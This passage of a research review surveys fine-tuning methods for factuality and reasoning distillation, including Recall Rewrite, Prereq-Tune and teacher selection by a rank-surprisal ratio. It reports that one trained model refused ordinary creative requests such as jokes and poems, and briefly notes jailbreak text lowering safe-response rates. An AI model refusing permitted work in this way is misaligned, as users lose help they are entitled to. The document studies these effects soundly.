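$$\#\{j : e_j \ge 1\} \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j : d_j \ge 1\} \le 2$$

At least two questions must get an answer that states the claim, because a single question might give the answer away. At most two may get an answer that contradicts it, which allows for a few badly worded questions.

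Suppose the reference answer is this biography: "Mary Anning was an English fossil collector. She was born in Lyme Regis in 1799. She found the first complete skeleton of a plesiosaur. Her life makes an inspiring story." The table gives invented results for its four factual claims. A question can count in both columns because its two answers may differ.

| Claim | Questions with an answer that states it | Questions with an answer that contradicts it | Decision |
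|---|---|---|---|
| Anning was an English fossil collector | 5 | 0 | Keep |
| Anning was born in Lyme Regis | 4 | 2 | Keep |
| Anning was born in 1799 | 3 | 3 | Delete |
| Anning found the first complete plesiosaur skeleton | 1 | 0 | Delete |

The model sometimes recalls the right year but gives a different one too often. Most of its answers about the skeleton mention only fossils in general, so they neither state nor contradict the claim. The last sentence stays because it is an opinion. GPT-5 mini makes the smallest edits that remove the unknown claims: "Mary Anning was an English fossil collector. She was born in Lyme Regis. Her life makes an inspiring story." Both deleted claims are true, but they were removed because this model can't reliably recall them, and a different base model would get a different target.

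The team applied the method to 3,467 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. Qwen3-4B, the main base model, knew 79% of the claims that needed knowledge. In one training answer, the method deleted the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of all matter, because all ten of the model's own answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all matter and energy combined.

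Other deletions were mistakes. The claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 failed the test even though nine of the ten answers gave the right year. The questions also asked for the city, which another claim already covered, and three answers named the wrong one. About 19% of the deleted claims were not contradicted by any answer, so some may have failed only because the labelling was strict. GPT-5 mini also replaced 302 answers with refusals, including seven that had no claims to delete.

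The calls to GPT-5 mini cost $44. At that rate, a million examples would cost about $13,000, plus the computing time for the base model's answers.

### Results on the same model

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on each set of targets and tested it on two sets of 500 prompts. The WildHalu prompts cover people, products, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The other set consists of requests for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, many of them little known. An automatic checker splits each response into claims and compares them with web pages or Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of claims that the evidence supported, leaving out refusals.

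| Training targets | WildHalu | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers (standard SFT) | 76.6% | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite also helped OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its share of supported claims rose from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies.

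### Why did the model's own answers not help?

FLAME did help in the original 2024 experiment. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, also on Open Assistant prompts. The biography score was 44.7% with human-written targets and 49.5% with FLAME's. The average biography had 7.3 fewer false claims and 1.2 fewer correct ones with FLAME. The score also rose on a second set of factual prompts, from 38.6% to 41.4%, but stayed level on a third.

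*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) supports the newer result. Training Llama 3 8B with FLAME lowered its accuracy on biographies from 32.7% to 30.3%.

Model size may explain the difference. FLAME doesn't check whether the base model's answers are true, so the targets contain false claims about as often as the model makes them, and a smaller model trains on more of its own mistakes. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B scored 53.1% on biographies with examples in its prompt, compared with 39.1% for the 7B version.

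Evidence Rewrite's results support this explanation, because the method starts from the same kind of answer and removes unsupported claims. Even without the step that lengthens answers, it scored 79.2% on WildHalu and 37.8% on biographies, higher than FLAME on both. Whether FLAME does harm is less certain, because FLAME and standard SFT both scored 74.4% on WildHalu under a second measure, which averages over responses instead of pooling all claims.

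### Changing only the share of known claims

The four methods differ in many ways besides how much unknown material they remove. To isolate that factor, the Aachen team built three training sets that used the same prompts and each contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in how many of the remaining knowledge-dependent claims Qwen3-4B knew.

| Known claims in the answers | Supported on WildHalu | Supported in biographies | Biography prompts refused |
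|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 of 500 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 of 500 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 of 500 |

Removing all unknown claims made a large difference, but raising the share of known claims from 0% to 50% made almost none. The model trained on ordinary human-written answers, in which about 79% of such claims were known, did slightly worse than the 0% and 50% models, though its training data had no added refusals. Most of the harm may therefore occur even when only a minority of claims are unknown. Training on a set with 90% known claims would test this, but apart from the human-written answers, the experiment has no sets between 50% and 100%, and it covers only one model.

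The answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the fully known set and 12.6 in the fully unknown set. This probably doesn't explain the result, since Liu and colleagues found that models that write more claims tend to be less accurate.

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained on fully known answers refused often. If the answered examples also contain unknown facts, refusals no longer separate what the model knows from what it doesn't. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that training on "I don't know" works only when it is the response to unfamiliar questions.

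Training on known claims is also not enough if the data contains few refusals. Reducing the number of refusals in the Recall Rewrite data from 302 to 100 lowered the share of supported claims in biographies from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's. On WildHalu, the share fell only from 84.2% to 82.8%. Much of Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies therefore comes from learning to refuse.

### The price in refusals and lost facts

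A model can raise its share of supported claims by saying less, so the next table shows the total number of claims over each set of 500 prompts. The numbers of unsupported claims are approximate, calculated from the percentages above.

| Training targets | WildHalu: supported / unsupported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported / unsupported | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 8,059 / 2,460 | 2 | 5,061 / 9,000 | 4 |
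| UNIT-cut | 8,111 / 1,880 | 0 | 5,043 / 6,140 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 / 1,160 | 55 | 2,561 / 2,000 | 252 |

UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims in biographies and a quarter on WildHalu, with almost no loss of supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed many more but also lost half of the supported claims in biographies. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful false claims are. If a true claim earns one point, Recall Rewrite scores higher than UNIT-cut when the penalty for a false claim is more than about 0.6 points on biographies, or about 2.7 points on WildHalu.

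FActScore, a common measure, does not distinguish refusals from fully accurate answers. The Aachen team calculates it as the average share of supported claims per response and counts a refusal as 100% supported, so a model that refused every prompt would score 100%. Recall Rewrite scores 76.4% on biographies, compared with 34.1% for standard SFT. But it refused 252 of the 500 prompts, so its average on the rest was about 52%.

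Most of the refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 refused biographies, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true. When asked about the Danish archer Maja Jager, for example, the standard model described a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. On WildHalu, however, the standard model was mostly correct about eight of the 55 refused subjects, including the blood thinner Lovenox, for which all 21 of its claims were true.

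The model also refused 66% of unanswerable questions about invented concepts, compared with 44% after standard SFT. But it refused more of the questions that had an answer, too.

The model also began refusing requests that need no facts. On IFEval, a test of following instructions such as word limits, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. These refusals account for its whole drop in score, from 57.5% to 54.3%. The training data contained similar mistakes, including a refusal to tell a funny joke. A rule against refusing when the method has deleted nothing would remove some of these mistakes.

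A developer can choose how cautious the model becomes. Stricter thresholds in Recall Rewrite generally raise the share of supported claims but lower their number. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) gives more direct control. The base model writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge with the reference answer removes the wrong statements from one of them. Using the worst answer makes the trained model cautious, and using the best makes it more forthcoming. In mathematics and programming, where later steps depend on earlier ones, the training answer stops at the first error with the words "Unsure from here". At the most cautious setting, the share of correct statements from Llama 3 70B rose from 51% to 87% across biographies, medicine, mathematics and programming, but its answers were about half as complete as after ordinary fine-tuning.

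Accuracy and coverage can also improve together. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen3-4B made more supported claims than any of the models above (8,722 on WildHalu and 6,100 in biographies), and a larger share of its claims was supported (85.9% and 60.5%). It had far more training, including stages after SFT, so the comparison doesn't show which part was responsible.

### Prereq-Tune: learning the facts first

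All four methods fit the targets to the model's knowledge. Liu and colleagues instead give the model the missing knowledge before it learns to answer, and take it away afterwards. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses two separate sets of LoRA weights, called adapters:

1. A knowledge adapter learns the facts behind the training answers, from many paraphrases of each fact.
2. With that adapter frozen in place, a skill adapter learns to write the answers.
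3. The developer removes the knowledge adapter and keeps the skill adapter.

During the second step, the model already knows everything the answers say, so it has no reason to guess. This makes it possible to train on invented people, about whom the base model knows nothing. Liu and colleagues created several knowledge adapters with different facts about the same invented person. One might hold only her birth year and another only her birthplace. When asked for her biography, the model has to write whatever the current adapter contains. The skill adapter minimises the total loss over all *K* versions:

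$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}}^{(k)} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\; D^{(k)}\big)$$

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, the two Δ terms for the adapters, and *D*⁽ᵏ⁾ for the answers that match version *k* of the facts. No fixed set of memorised facts could fit all the versions, so the skill adapter has to learn to use the facts stored in the rest of the model.

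The first two results columns show accuracy for Llama 3 8B on real people and real medical subjects.

| Training method | Biographies | Medical subjects | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT on real data | 32.7% | 69.9% | 20.8 |
| SFT on invented data, without the first step | 15.4% | 64.4% | 20.6 |
| Prereq-Tune on invented data | 45.3% | 74.4% | 16.0 |

Training on the same invented people halved the accuracy of biographies when the first step was skipped, but raised it by more than 12 points when that step was included. Prereq-Tune's biographies were shorter than those from standard SFT, but both had about seven correct claims per biography, estimated by multiplying length by accuracy. Prereq-Tune's had about 9 false claims, compared with about 14 for standard SFT. Liu and colleagues also trained models to write biographies of different lengths, and Prereq-Tune was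 the most accurate at every length.

A simpler approach is to drop whole training examples that are unfamiliar to the model. *PRISM* (2026) describes one such method, NOVA. This approach did less well overall when Liu and colleagues trained only on subjects that the model knew or that were popular on Wikipedia. Accuracy rose to 41.2% on biographies but fell to 65.9% on medical subjects.

Two further tests suggest that the adapters separate facts from skill as intended. Liu and colleagues gave two new knowledge adapters conflicting facts about the same invented people, such as whether one was an astrophysicist or an architect. With either adapter in place, the model gave the answer that matched that adapter's facts about 95% of the time. After they removed the knowledge adapters used in training, the model correctly answered only 4% of questions about the invented training facts, the same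 as a model that had never seen those facts.

The method can also teach a model to abstain. The developer knows exactly which facts about an invented person the model lacks, and can set "I don't know" as the target answer for questions about them. This worked only slightly better than ordinary abstention training. The model correctly answered 54.9% of the questions whose answers it knew, up from 53.2%, and still abstained on about a third of them.

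## Does a stronger model write better training responses?

A stronger model does not reliably write better responses for teaching reasoning. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned five student models on each teacher's responses. A student with 4 billion parameters scored higher after training on responses from another model of the same size than on responses from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A correct response can still suit a particular student badly, and several measures are designed to estimate this fit before training.

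### Eleven teachers and five students

The responses were reasoning traces, in which a model writes out its thinking before answering. The students were base models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. Yang and colleagues generated three sets of traces per teacher, trained each student on each set separately and averaged the results. The table covers six of the teachers and two of the students. Scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over four mathematics tests.

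| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-4B after training | Qwen-3-14B after training | Average trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 12,078 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3 | 47.9 | 66.7 | 2,552 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2 | 61.2 | 77.4 | 9,070 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 72.7 | 40.2 | 54.1 | 3,643 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8B | 82.5 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 10,474 |
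| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3 | 61.9 | 76.8 | 13,146 |

The smaller student scored 6.1 points higher when trained on responses from Qwen-3-4B-Thinking than on responses from DeepSeek-R1, while the larger student did about equally well with either. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models were poor teachers for most students.

Yang and colleagues compare rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Students' scores had an average correlation of 0.01 with their teacher's size and 0.23 with their teacher's own test score.

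Qwen-3-4B-Thinking is small, but its own score was within four points of DeepSeek-R1's. The two teachers whose own scores were lowest were also among the four worst teachers for both Qwen-3 students. The results are therefore strong evidence against choosing a teacher by size, but weaker evidence against choosing one that is good at the task.

### What else differed between the teachers?

The teachers differed in trace length as well as strength. The two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 wrote traces of about 2,600 to 3,800 tokens on average, while the other eight teachers averaged 8,800 to 13,100. These three were the worst teachers for four of the five students. Their students trained on less than half as many tokens and probably also learned to reason more briefly. Brevity could explain much of the GPT-OSS result, but it doesn't explain the differences among the other eight teachers. The two that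 wrote the longest traces, Qwen-3-4B-Thinking and Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, were the best and second-worst of the eight for Qwen-3-4B.

The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B are evidence against another possible explanation, that students do better with teachers from their own model family. Four of the students are Qwen models and several Qwen teachers did well, but LLaMA-3.1-8B also did best with a Qwen teacher, Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, at 28.2%. It reached only 23.7% with Nemotron-Super, which NVIDIA built from a LLaMA model.

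Correctness seems to matter less here. Yang and colleagues kept wrong answers, and 78% to 86% of each teacher's traces were correct. Phi-4 and Qwen-3-8B were both right about 80% of the time, yet Qwen-3-4B scored 40.2% after learning from one and 61.2% after learning from the other. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) scores a trace's quality separately from its fit to the student, on the grounds that incorrect or incoherent reasoning teaches flawed patterns to any model. That is reasonable, but once most traces are correct, quality may not explain why some teachers are better than others.

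### Steps that are too large and wording that is too strange

A correct trace may not help if the student can't follow its steps. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested this by giving students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution to finish. Each student made four attempts from each starting point, on the same 1,000 solutions. A student with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, one with 1.7 billion 85.5%, and one with 4 billion 91.9%.

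The smallest student's success rate varied widely between solutions. On the half it found harder to continue, it succeeded 48.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% on the other half. The 4-billion-parameter student completed 84.8% of that same harder half. Some of this difference must come from the larger student's ability to solve the problems without help. Still, the smallest student often failed even when given part of a correct solution, so it may learn to copy the steps of such solutions without being able to use them.

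The wording can also be unfamiliar to the student. In one trace from Yang and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B writes "Check no extra trick: cross product magnitude? Not needed." For the student Qwen-2.5-7B, "no" was only the 504th most likely token after "Check", and "trick" the 1,414th most likely after "extra". The surprisal of "trick" was 10.7, so it adds as much to the loss as about 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9. Training on many traces like this pushes the student hard towards a clipped style that has little to do with mathematics. A stronger teacher's traces may also contain facts that the student never learned, and training on these can teach it to guess.

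### Smaller students need more familiar responses

A student may also be too small to learn what a trace contains, however long it trains. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) cites a 2025 paper, *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, which found that small models often learn more from shorter reasoning or weaker teachers. In their own experiment, Dang, Just and Jia measure a response's difficulty by how likely the student is to write it.

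Two teachers, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, answered about 12,000 math problems. For each student, Dang and colleagues built one training set from the most likely response to each problem and another from the least likely. The table gives averages over ten tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Student's parameters | After one pass: likely / unlikely responses | After five passes: likely / unlikely responses |
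|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 21.8% / 13.3% | 23.4% / 15.6% |
| 3B | 29.7% / 18.7% | 32.1% / 25.5% |
| 4B | 44.1% / 35.0% | 47.8% / 45.3% |
| 7B | 45.9% / 38.3% | 47.5% / 48.5% |
| 8B | 68.6% / 64.7% | 69.6% / 71.1% |

After one pass through the training data, every student did better with likely responses. After five passes, the two largest students did slightly better with unlikely responses, but the two smallest still did much better with likely ones. In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on unlikely responses copied out the question and then repeated the number 2023.

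The late lead of 1.0 to 1.5 points is less certain than the early deficit. Each score is the best of 20 checkpoints, chosen separately for every test, and some tests are very small. The 7-billion-parameter student is a specialist mathematics model and the 3-billion one is an instruction-tuned model, so the students differ in type as well as size. There were only two teachers, and the likely responses probably came mostly from the Qwen teacher, so the experiment may partly compare the two teachers' styles.

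Dang and colleagues also derive the effect of capacity for a simple linear classifier trained on a teacher's soft targets. If *w*₀ is the student's starting point and *w*\* is the teacher, training ends at

$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P\,(w_* - w_0)$$

where *P* keeps only the part of the difference that the data reveal and the student can represent. A small student therefore ignores whatever lies outside its reach. This explains why it gains less from difficult data, but not why it starts to repeat itself.

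### Measuring how familiar a response is

The simplest measure of fit is a response's average surprisal per token under the student before training, *S* = *L*/*T*, where *L* is the SFT loss and *T* is the number of tokens. The GRAPE selection method picks the response with the lowest *S*. Just, Ko and Jia (2025) found in *The Signal Is in the Steps* that this works when all the candidates come from one teacher. They divided QwQ-32B's traces into thirds by surprisal and trained the same student on each third. The student scored 38.2% after training on the third with the lowest surprisal, 34.9% after the middle third and 32.0% after the highest.

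The familiarity measure failed when Just and colleagues compared different teachers. Of the three, Qwen3-32B wrote the most familiar traces, but the students trained on them performed worst. The researchers then pooled the three teachers' correct traces for 817 problems and selected one trace per problem.

| Selection rule | Student with 7B parameters | Student with 32B parameters |
|---|---|---|
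| Random | 40.7% | 65.1% |
| Lowest surprisal over the whole response | 41.2% | 63.2% |
| Lowest surprisal over a short local context | 44.0% | 72.6% |

For the larger student, choosing by whole-response surprisal was worse than choosing at random. Yang and colleagues found a similar but smaller shortfall for Qwen-3-4B, which scored 53.3% with the lowest-surprisal traces and 53.9% with random ones. The other four students in their experiment did slightly better with the lowest-surprisal traces than with random ones.

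Long traces can look familiar to the student simply because they repeat themselves. In one example from Just and colleagues, a trace reaches the answer 177 and then repeats it twice. The student assigns the last digit a probability of 16% the first time, 90.4% the second and 99.99% the third. The repetitions lower the average surprisal without making the calculation easier to learn. Stock phrases such as "Okay, so" have the same effect.

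Just and colleagues' alternative is to split a response into *p* steps and give the student only the problem and the *k* steps before the one it is scoring:

$$S_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|}\log \pi_\theta(s_{i,t} \mid x,\, s_{i-k},\dots,s_{i-1},\, s_{i,<t})$$

Here |*s*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in step *i*. The student can no longer copy from much earlier steps, and each step counts equally regardless of its length. This measure ranked the three teachers correctly for both students. When Just and colleagues lengthened the context to include half or more of the earlier steps, the ranking was wrong again. But with a short context, a step that follows correctly from a much earlier mistake can still score well. Just and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using only traces with correct final answers.

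Both measures need complete traces, which are expensive to generate for every possible teacher. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, instead have each teacher rephrase a sample of problems in at most 100 tokens. The score for teacher *i* is the student's average loss on its rephrasings *r*ᵢⱼ of problems *x*ⱼ:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_j\left[L(r_{ij} \mid x_j)\right]$$

They then trained students on 1,000 full responses from each teacher, and students whose teachers had higher scores did worse. The measure takes little compute, but it tests only whether the student is used to the teacher's language. A teacher that restates a problem in ordinary words but skips half the steps in solving it could still get a low score.

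### The rank-surprisal ratio

All three measures favour familiar text, but a response that the student would have written anyway teaches it very little. Yang and colleagues compare the scores of six teachers for Qwen-2.5-7B. Magistral-Small's traces had the lowest average surprisal, at 0.55, and the student trained on them reached 47.6%. It reached 52.0% with Qwen-3-8B's traces, which had a surprisal of 0.65, but only 42.7% with GPT-OSS-20B's, which had a surprisal of 1.36.

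To separate useful novelty from strangeness, Yang and colleagues add each token's rank, which is 1 for the token the student considers most likely, 2 for the next, and so on. A token can have a low probability and still rank near the top if the student spreads its probability over many options. Their rank-surprisal ratio is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \min(\text{rank}_t,\,100)}{\sum_t \text{surprisal}_t}$$

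and a lower value means a better fit. The next table works it out for three invented traces of three tokens each.

| Trace | Probabilities | Ranks | Total rank, capped at 100 per token | Total surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected but highly ranked | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08 | 3, 4, 3 | 10 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Foreign | 0.001, 0.0005, 0.0001 | 60, 90, 400 | 250 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Predictable | 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.18 | 17 |

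The first trace has the best ratio. The student gives its tokens low probability but ranks each among its top four choices. The foreign trace has three times the first trace's surprisal but 25 times its total rank. The predictable trace has the worst ratio, although it would rank first by average surprisal. Real traces mix all three kinds of token, and the teachers' average ratios lie between about 2.6 and 4.1.

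Dividing the totals, instead of averaging the tokens' ratios, stops predictable tokens from dominating the result. An average would include a ratio of 10,000 for a token with a probability of 0.9999.

### How well do the measures predict results?

Yang and colleagues ranked the 11 teachers by each measure and compared each ranking with the students' scores after training. The correlations are averages over the five students, ignoring sign.

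| Measure | Correlation with students' scores |
|---|---|
| Teacher's own score | 0.23 |
| Share of correct traces | 0.33 |
| Average surprisal | 0.49 |
| Local surprisal | 0.51 |
| Average trace length | 0.53 |
| Average rank | 0.59 |
| Length and frequency of words such as "check" and "perhaps" | 0.65 |
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 0.86 |

Local surprisal did barely better than the whole-response version here, despite its large advantage in Just and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues averaged it over tokens instead of steps, which may have removed part of the benefit. Just and colleagues' success in ranking teachers is also based on only three of them, which can be ordered in only six ways.

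Trace length could have inflated the correlations, because the three teachers with short traces had high surprisal and their students performed poorly. For the other eight teachers, the average correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.7 for the ratio and close to zero for average surprisal. So average surprisal mostly separated the three teachers with short traces from the rest, while the ratio also helps to choose among the other eight.

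There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.86 correlation. First, it depends heavily on the cap on ranks, falling to 0.82 with a cap of 500 and to 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. Second, the correlation was still 0.79 when Yang and colleagues calculated the ratio with Qwen-3-14B's probabilities for all five students. Most of what the ratio measures therefore seems to be a general property of a teacher's traces, and fit to the individual student seems to add less.

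The ratio also worked for choosing individual traces. For each problem, Yang and colleagues selected one of 33 candidates, three from each teacher. Averaged over the five students, random selection gave 44.0%, selection by lowest surprisal 45.1%, by a judge model's ratings 48.5%, and by the ratio 51.3%. Also requiring a correct answer lowered the ratio's result to 50.7%.

Much of this gain comes from avoiding poor teachers. QwQ-32B supplied between 45% and 77% of the selected traces, and using its traces for every problem would have given an average of 50.1%. When Yang and colleagues removed QwQ-32B and three other teachers, selection by the ratio raised Qwen-2.5-7B to 50.0%, less than the 52.0% it had reached when trained on Qwen-3-8B's traces alone. Selection also matters less when a developer can train on everything. LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 28.5% with 5,000 selected traces and 41.5% with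 55,000 unselected ones, although the two strongest students did better with the selected set.

These results suggest that a good training response contains steps the student would rarely choose, but that most of its tokens are among the student's most likely predictions. Larger students and longer training probably allow for more novelty, as Dang and colleagues found.

Newer methods aim for this balance in different ways. *MI-Distillation* (2026) discards incorrect traces, then scores each remaining token on its surprisal and on whether the student can learn it. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) keeps the student's own reasoning up to the point where it went wrong, then chooses the candidate correction whose first eight sentences are most likely under the student model. The correction is already new to the student, since the student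 made a mistake there, so the measure only has to check that the correction is easy to follow. If no candidate suits the student, a developer can rewrite one.

### When are a model's own traces enough?

A model's own traces are the most familiar to it, so they should help most when the model has an ability that it doesn't normally use. *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Do, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this with GPT-OSS-20B, which can run at low or high reasoning effort. The researchers trained it on 922 questions about long collections of documents. The model that wrote the traces saw the verified answer and explained how to reach it from the documents. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote the traces itself, it was trained on samples it had written with the answer as a hint, much as in STaR. The scores are averages over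 five tests.

| Who wrote the traces | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B itself | 42.4% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.2% | 53.2% |

At low effort, the model gained 4.4 points from its own traces, as much as from the larger model's. At high effort, its own traces lowered its score slightly, while the larger model's still added 4.3 points. The drop came entirely from one test, OfficeQA, and the average of the other four hardly changed. Do and colleagues conclude that the model's own reasoning patterns contain nothing new for it at high effort. Part of the low-effort gain may come from reasoning for longer, since models trained on the larger model's traces wrote much longer responses, especially at low effort.

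GPT-OSS-120B was a useful teacher here, although it was one of the worst for the Qwen and LLaMA students. The tasks differ, but the result is consistent with the idea that fit matters, because this student belongs to the same family as the teacher and already reasons in a similar style. Do and colleagues chose teachers from the student's own family for this reason.

At low effort, the larger model's strength alone did not produce the gain, and the verified answer mattered more than which of the two models wrote the trace. In a separate set of runs, where the untrained model averaged 36.9%, Do and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B answer the questions without seeing the verified answers. Training on all of its traces gave 38.3%, and training only on the 673 that reached the right answer gave 36.9%. Training on traces written with the verified answer in view gave 43.1%.

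## Can an outside answer be turned into the model's own words?

A developer with a good answer in an unsuitable style can keep its content in two ways. One is to rewrite the answer to resemble the target model's own output, then run ordinary SFT on it. The other is to show the model the original answer and use the model's resulting token probabilities as soft targets. Each method has beaten SFT on the original answers in some experiments. But rewriting towards a known answer can ruin the reasoning, and one form of the soft-target method failed badly on news the model had never seen.

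### Familiar wording or more detail?

In 2024, small models often learned more from GPT-4's solutions than from human ones, and a common explanation was that GPT-4 spelled out more steps. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) tested that explanation on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, with at most 1,000 training examples per task. The table shows Mistral's results on algebra problems.

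| Training answers | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 162 | 20.6% |
| GPT-4, no special instructions | 329 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4, told to go step by step | 452 | 23.9% |
| GPT-4, adding detailed steps to the human answer | 484 | 22.3% |

The two most detailed sets produced at most about a third of the gain from GPT-4's ordinary answers, so more detail can't be the whole explanation.

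To vary only the wording, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase their own answers, then sorted the versions into a familiar and an unfamiliar set for each student. They measured familiarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on GPT-4's familiar set, which had a perplexity of 2.1, and 23.1% after training on the unfamiliar set, which had a perplexity of 4.7. Across two generators, two students and three tasks, training on the familiar set gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 4.7 points and a minimum of 0.1.

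The comparison may not fully isolate familiarity. All six scores for Claude's familiar set are identical to those for its original answers, so the experiment seems to have compared originals with paraphrases. A paraphrase may also be clumsier than the original or contain a new mistake.

### Letting the model restate the answer

Ren and colleagues also had Mistral rewrite the human answers, using two of its own correct solutions as examples of style. They kept only the rewrites that still reached the right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 73.7% of the rewrites passed this check. Training on those gave 51.0% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for training on the full set of human answers.

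On algebra, only 24% of the rewrites passed. Training on these roughly 240 rewrites gave a score of 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for the human answers to the same problems and 20.6% for all 1,000 human answers. The model's own wording helped slightly when the problems were the same, but discarding the failed rewrites removed about three quarters of the data and probably most of the hard problems.

An advantage of rewriting over rejection sampling is that it can preserve sound reasoning. On a multiple-choice common-sense test, Mistral scored 58.6% after training on its own correct attempts, many of which reached the right option through bad reasoning. It scored 69.0% after training on its rewrites of human explanations.

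In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) kept the original answer whenever a rewrite failed the check, so they didn't lose any problems. They gave the model an instruction and a reference answer, and asked it to write its own response using the reference as a guide. They then removed the reference and trained the model on its response, which is self-distillation in the sense of training on the model's own samples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

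| Training data | Function calls | Arithmetic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| Function calls, original answers | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Function calls, restated answers | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| Arithmetic, original answers | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Arithmetic, restated answers | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| Programming, original answers | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Programming, restated answers | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

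Restating answers in the model's own words made little difference on the task the model was trained for. The function-call percentages are consistent with a test of 112 questions, where a difference of 1.8 points would be two questions. The benefit is clearer on other tasks, such as arithmetic after training on function calls.

General helpfulness changed even more. Before SFT, a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model on 66.0% of general requests. This fell to 23.4% after SFT on the original arithmetic answers but was 66.7% after SFT on the restated ones. The original answers are terse, so the model had probably learned to be terse everywhere. Restating the answers was less effective at preserving safety. When harmful requests came with text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, the share of safe responses fell from 88.9% to 54.8% with the original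 answers and to 65.6% with the restated ones.

These results are for an old model, and the benefits were smaller for Llama 3 8B. After training on function calls, it scored 43.8% on that task with restated answers and 42.9% with the originals. Its arithmetic score fell from 81.6% to 79.5% with restated answers and to 77.8% with the originals. Restated answers also keep any facts the model doesn't know, unless the developer removes them with a method such as Recall Rewrite.

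### Reasoning that works backwards from the answer

A worked solution gives the model reasoning to restate in its own words. If the developer has only the final answer, the model has to invent the reasoning, as in STaR, which gives the model the correct answer as a hint.

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the harm that can come from showing a model the answer before it writes a solution. They had Qwen3-8B solve each of 935 mathematics problems twice, first seeing only the problem, and then also seeing the answer and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. Every solution reached the correct answer. They then trained one copy of the model on the solutions written without the answer and another copy on those written with it.

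The untrained model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the other copy scored 78.9%. On the much harder AIME problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%.

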